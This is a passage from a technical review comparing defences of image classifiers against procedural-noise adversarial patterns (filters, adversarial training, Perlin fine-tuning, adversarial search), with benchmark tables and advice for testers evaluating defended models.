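Co and colleagues retrained Inception v3 with a median filter in front of it, which replaces each pixel value with the median of the values around it. They tested it on the same 5,000 images as in their main experiment, with 1,000 patterns each of Gabor and Perlin noise. The filter lowered the mean and median universal evasion rates by 7.2 to 10.8 percentage points for Gabor noise and by 13.2 to 16.9 points for Perlin noise. Without the filter, the median Perlin pattern at ε = 16 had a universal evasion rate of 57.7%. A reduction of this size would still leave that rate above 40%, almost twice the network's ordinary error.

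The reduction was similar at ε = 4, 8, 12 and 16. This is odd, because fainter patterns cause fewer errors for a filter to prevent. Retraining may have made the network more accurate in general. Comparing it with a second network, retrained for just as long without the filter, would show how much the filter contributed.

A median filter removes isolated specks but not bands. On a plain background, a pattern of +ε and −ε contains only two pixel values, so the filter always outputs one of them and the noise keeps its full amplitude. Straight stripes pass through a 3 × 3 window unchanged if they are at least two pixels wide, and through a 5 × 5 window if they are at least three. Co and colleagues also suspect that the patterns survive because they swing between their minimum and maximum values. The filter worked better against Perlin noise, whose strongest patterns on Inception v3 have narrow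 bands.

Yan and colleagues tested Gaussian, median and bilateral filters against noise at ε = 0.0465, or about 12 on the 0–255 scale. A bilateral filter averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar value, so it smooths faint patterns but keeps sharp edges. None of the filters helped on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 the bilateral filter raised VGG-19's accuracy under simplex and Worley noise from 63–71% to about 86%. A denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise, raised it to 86–87%.

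Image size is a simpler explanation for why filtering fails than the large number of classes, which Yan and colleagues suggest. With 100 random points, Worley cells are about 3 pixels wide on CIFAR-10 and 22 pixels wide on a 224-pixel ImageNet photograph, so a five-pixel window covers a whole cell in the small image but only a fraction of one in the large image. Yan and colleagues also did not retrain their pretrained ImageNet networks on filtered images, which may be why the median filter helped Co and colleagues but not them.

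*Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), the first work devoted to this problem, used a more elaborate filter, in which a trained network cleaned the image before it reached the classifier and a detector examined what the network had removed. It predates procedural noise attacks, so it did not test them.

### Results on the RealSafe benchmark

Yan and colleagues also tested published defences from the RealSafe benchmark, again at ε = 0.0465. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet. The Gaussian noise column is a fairly strong random baseline, because the noise has a standard deviation of 50 grey levels and clipping sets about four fifths of its values to the limit.

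| Defence | Gaussian noise | Gabor | Perlin | Worley, 50 points | Worley, 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Inception v3) | 78.0% | 57.9% | 53.4% | 32.9% | 32.3% |
| JPEG compression | 77.1% | 55.8% | 55.5% | 33.1% | 34.4% |
| Random resizing and padding | 75.1% | 54.0% | 52.0% | 30.5% | 31.9% |
| Fewer brightness levels | 65.8% | 53.4% | 55.4% | 44.0% | 45.3% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 74.1% | 62.4% | 64.7% | 52.7% | 55.9% |
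| Adversarial logit pairing | 48.4% | 46.0% | 46.2% | 38.6% | 46.2% |
| Feature denoising | 64.2% | 63.0% | 63.4% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The table leaves out simplex noise, which had little effect even on the undefended network in this benchmark.

JPEG compression and random resizing made almost no difference. Rounding pixel values to fewer brightness levels helped by 11 to 13 points under Worley noise but hurt by 12 points under Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, however, JPEG compression lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-56 under 100-point Worley noise from 51.6% to 43.7%.

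The defences in the last three rows all involve training on gradient attacks. Feature denoising also adds layers that smooth the network's internal features. It was the only defence whose accuracy hardly depended on the noise, but it was 14 percentage points less accurate than the undefended network under Gaussian noise. If Gaussian noise stands in for ordinary images, feature denoising gives higher average accuracy than the undefended network only when more than about 31% of the images carry 100-point Worley noise. For ensemble adversarial training, the threshold is about 14%. A developer who expects a deliberate attacker may accept the lower accuracy, because the attacker decides which images carry the noise.

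### Two studies of ensemble adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training computes its attacks on the network in training. Ensemble adversarial training also uses attacks computed on other networks, so that the network does not just learn to resist attacks based on its own gradients. Yan and colleagues conclude that it is effective against procedural noise, whereas Co and colleagues conclude that it did not significantly reduce the success of their attack. Co and colleagues tested it on Inception-ResNet v2 at ε = 16, with these error rates:

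| Test | Ordinary training | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| One strong Perlin pattern | 58.2% | 45.9% |
| Best of 1,000 Perlin patterns for each image | 87.0% | 79.4% |
| Best of 1,000 Gabor patterns for each image | 81.1% | 72.7% |
| Best of 10,000 random-sign patterns for each image | 38.7% | 37.5% |

The two studies disagree mostly because they count successful attacks differently. Yan and colleagues measured accuracy under a single pattern, and ensemble training raised it by 11 points for Perlin noise. When Co and colleagues tested a single pattern, the same kind of training lowered the error rate by 12 points. Co and colleagues base their pessimistic conclusion on their best-of-1,000 test, which counts an attack as successful if any of the 1,000 patterns fools the model on a given image.

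A partial defence looks weaker the more patterns an attacker can try. Among images that the network classified correctly, the single Perlin pattern fooled about 48% before the training and 32% after. If patterns succeeded independently, at least one of ten such patterns would fool 99.9% of images before the training and 98% after. Real patterns tend to fool the same images, so the actual rates rise more slowly, but extra tries still help the attacker.

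The single-pattern test may also overstate how well the defence works. On the undefended networks, the strongest Perlin patterns had a high sine frequency, while the defended network was more vulnerable to broad bands. For Gabor noise, the correlation between stripe period and evasion rate was highest on the defended network, at 0.90. Co and colleagues suspect that the gradient attacks used in training consisted mostly of fine detail, so the network learned little about broad patterns.

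### PGD training and learned perturbations

Training on PGD attacks gave better results on CIFAR-10. An ordinary ResNet-56 had 91.8% accuracy under Gaussian noise but only 48% to 63% under Perlin, simplex and Worley noise. A network trained on PGD attacks stayed between 85% and 87% under every noise tested. TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances robustness against ordinary accuracy, stayed between 83% and 85%. Random self-ensemble, which adds random noise inside the network and averages several predictions, did about as well without training on gradient attacks.

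These results apply to fixed patterns on tiny images. On ImageNet, training a ResNet-50 on pixel attacks gave it almost no protection against Kaufmann and colleagues' optimised Gabor noise.

Resistance to procedural noise may not extend to other universal perturbations either. In another test by Yan and colleagues, the network with feature denoising was 43% to 48% accurate under patterns computed on GoogLeNet or VGG-19, compared with 63% under simplex and Worley noise. Ensemble adversarial training changed accuracy under the same patterns by −1 to +9 points. Yan and colleagues do not state the perturbation budget of these patterns, so they may have been stronger than the noise.

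### Training on Perlin noise

A more direct remedy is to add procedural noise to the training images. Tang, Zhang and colleagues did this with EfficientNet-B0, a small ImageNet classifier, in *Perlin Noise Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021). Training from scratch on noisy images did not get past 60% accuracy, so they fine-tuned a pretrained network for two epochs (passes through the training data).

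| EfficientNet-B0 | Accuracy under Perlin noise | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 34.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| After fine-tuning on Perlin noise | 59.5% | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| After fine-tuning, with Perlin noise added to every input | – | 27.8% | 22.7% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy under Perlin noise by about 25 points but did not protect against PGD. The last row describes an attempt to disrupt gradient attacks by adding Perlin noise to each image before classifying it. Tang and colleagues computed those attacks on the network without the added noise, so an attacker who knew about it could probably do better.

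The training lowered accuracy on clean images to 71.0% after two epochs, compared with the 77% or so that EfficientNet-B0 normally reaches. Fine-tuning only the last layer gave 46% to 48% accuracy on noisy validation images, compared with 67.6% for fine-tuning the whole network. This is consistent with the weakness being in earlier layers, which stay frozen when only the last one is trained.

Generating the noise takes little compute. One Perlin pattern took 52 milliseconds on a CPU, while one FGSM attack took 115 milliseconds on a GPU. Tang and colleagues also used Bayesian optimisation to find a damaging pattern for each training image, but this always produced a less accurate network than random patterns did. Their program stored each successful pattern and tried it first on later images, so the network may have seen too few different patterns.

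They then fine-tuned an Inception v3 that already had ensemble adversarial training. Its accuracy under Perlin noise rose from 20.6% to 73.6%, while its accuracy under FGSM and PGD fell by less than a percentage point, to 75.9% and 72.9%. The improvement under Perlin noise may be overstated. The 20.6% matches a preliminary experiment in the same paper, in which 2,063 of 10,000 images survived a Bayesian search, compared with 3,390 under random patterns. If the score before fine-tuning came from a search and the score after it from random patterns, part of the improvement came from an easier test. The paper also does not give ε for the noise or the gradient attacks.

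### Why training on noise does not stop pixel attacks

Tang and colleagues cite a 1995 result by Christopher Bishop that training with small random noise is equivalent to penalising a network's sensitivity. They note that this result does not apply exactly to Perlin noise, but that an approximate version helps explain their results.

Let f(x) be the network's output, y the correct output, J the matrix of how fast each output changes with each pixel value, and ξ noise that averages zero. For small noise, f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + Jξ, and the average squared error is

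E‖f(x + ξ) − y‖² ≈ ‖f(x) − y‖² + tr(J C Jᵀ)

where C is the covariance matrix of the noise, which records how strongly each pair of pixel values varies together, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The extra term is the network's average squared response to the noise, so training with noise teaches the network to respond less to it.

If every pixel value varies independently with variance σ², the extra term is σ² times the sum of the squared entries of J, and it penalises sensitivity in every direction equally. With Perlin noise, neighbouring pixels vary together, so the term mainly penalises responses to bands and blobs. The network can remain very sensitive to fine speckle, which a gradient attack can exploit.

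Jacobian regularisation penalises the entries of J directly, without any noise. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) applied it in a second phase after ordinary training, which improved resistance to FGSM and two other gradient attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Combining it with adversarial training improved resistance further. Co and colleagues suggest trying it against procedural noise because it does not depend on a particular attack.

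A network can also become more resistant to Perlin noise without training on it. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, trained an image generator to produce digits that were hard for a classifier but still resembled the training data, and then trained the classifier on them. On MNIST, accuracy under Perlin noise rose from 67.2% to 81.5%, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images raised accuracy under Perlin noise almost as much, to 79.7%, but lowered clean accuracy from 85.6% to 79.0%. The classifier had only eight hidden units, and the noise could change a pixel by at least three quarters of the range from black to white, so this is weak evidence about faint noise on photographs. The experiment did not include pixel attacks.

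### Searching for hard cases during training

Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, search a generator's parameters throughout training. Their generators draw complete 3D scenes from 13 to 69 parameters, such as layout, lighting and pose. They do not add noise to photographs, but the method would suit a noise generator too. It aims for

min over θ of max over u of ℓ(θ, u)

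where θ is the network's weights, u the generator's parameters and ℓ the error on the resulting scene. In other words, the training tries to minimise the worst error that any setting can cause.

One eighth of each training batch is random scenes. The rest comes from 16 parallel searches, each moving toward scenes with larger errors. The program regularly restarts searches that find only easy scenes or come too close to another search. The restarts preserve the variety that the stored Perlin patterns of Tang and colleagues may have lacked.

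Across four sets of scenes, the method reduced the worst observed error by an average factor of 2.11 compared with training on random scenes. In human pose estimation, for example, the worst error fell from 742 to 389 millimetres, while the median error rose from 16 to 27. The main experiments do not test whether the improvement extends to pixel attacks. The argument about Perlin training suggests that it might not, since the searches never produce speckle.

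### Testing the defended model

A tester should search for new patterns on the defended model, because the fix can change which patterns work. A defence that blocks narrow bands may leave the model open to broad ones, as happened with ensemble adversarial training. The search should cover the whole parameter range, use seeds that did not occur in training, and include noise families that the developer did not train on. Ensemble adversarial training left Inception v3 with 64.7% accuracy under Perlin noise but 52.7% under 50-point Worley noise.

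Testing a model only with randomly chosen patterns can miss most of its vulnerability. In a CIFAR-10 experiment by Tang and colleagues, random Perlin patterns had a success rate of 29%, but a Bayesian search made the network misclassify 9,997 of 10,000 images.

Nugent and Deng provide a good example of such a search. They tested each network with six search methods and a million queries per method, and also tried the worst scenes found for each network on all the others. A search over four noise parameters would need far fewer queries, but reusing patterns found on other models takes almost no computation. They also show why a weak search can be misleading. On one set of scenes, their defence performed well against moderate searches, but its worst error rose rapidly under the strongest ones.

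If the fix involves training, one run may not be representative. In a 15-run repeat of one experiment, two of Nugent and Deng's networks had worst errors above 40 degrees, while the median across the runs was 24.5 degrees. Each new version of a model therefore needs its own test, even if the training method has not changed.

The random-noise baseline shows whether a fix has reduced the effect of the procedural patterns in particular. In Yan and colleagues' results, the gap between accuracy under Gaussian noise and accuracy under 100-point Worley noise was 46 percentage points for the undefended Inception v3, 18 with ensemble adversarial training and 1 with feature denoising. The gap was 2 percentage points with adversarial logit pairing, but that network was less than 50% accurate under any noise. The tester should therefore also report clean accuracy and count how many clean images the fix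 causes the model to misclassify.

The last test is a gradient attack on the complete system, including any filter or added noise. If the system rounds pixel values, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the tester can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient but keep it when checking the result. If the system adds random noise, the tester can average the gradient over many draws. The tester can then check the gradient attack against procedural noise. The ensemble-trained Inception v3 of Tang and colleagues had 73.5% accuracy under PGD but 20.6% under Perlin noise. A tester who gets such a result at equal budgets should fix the PGD attack before concluding that the defence works.
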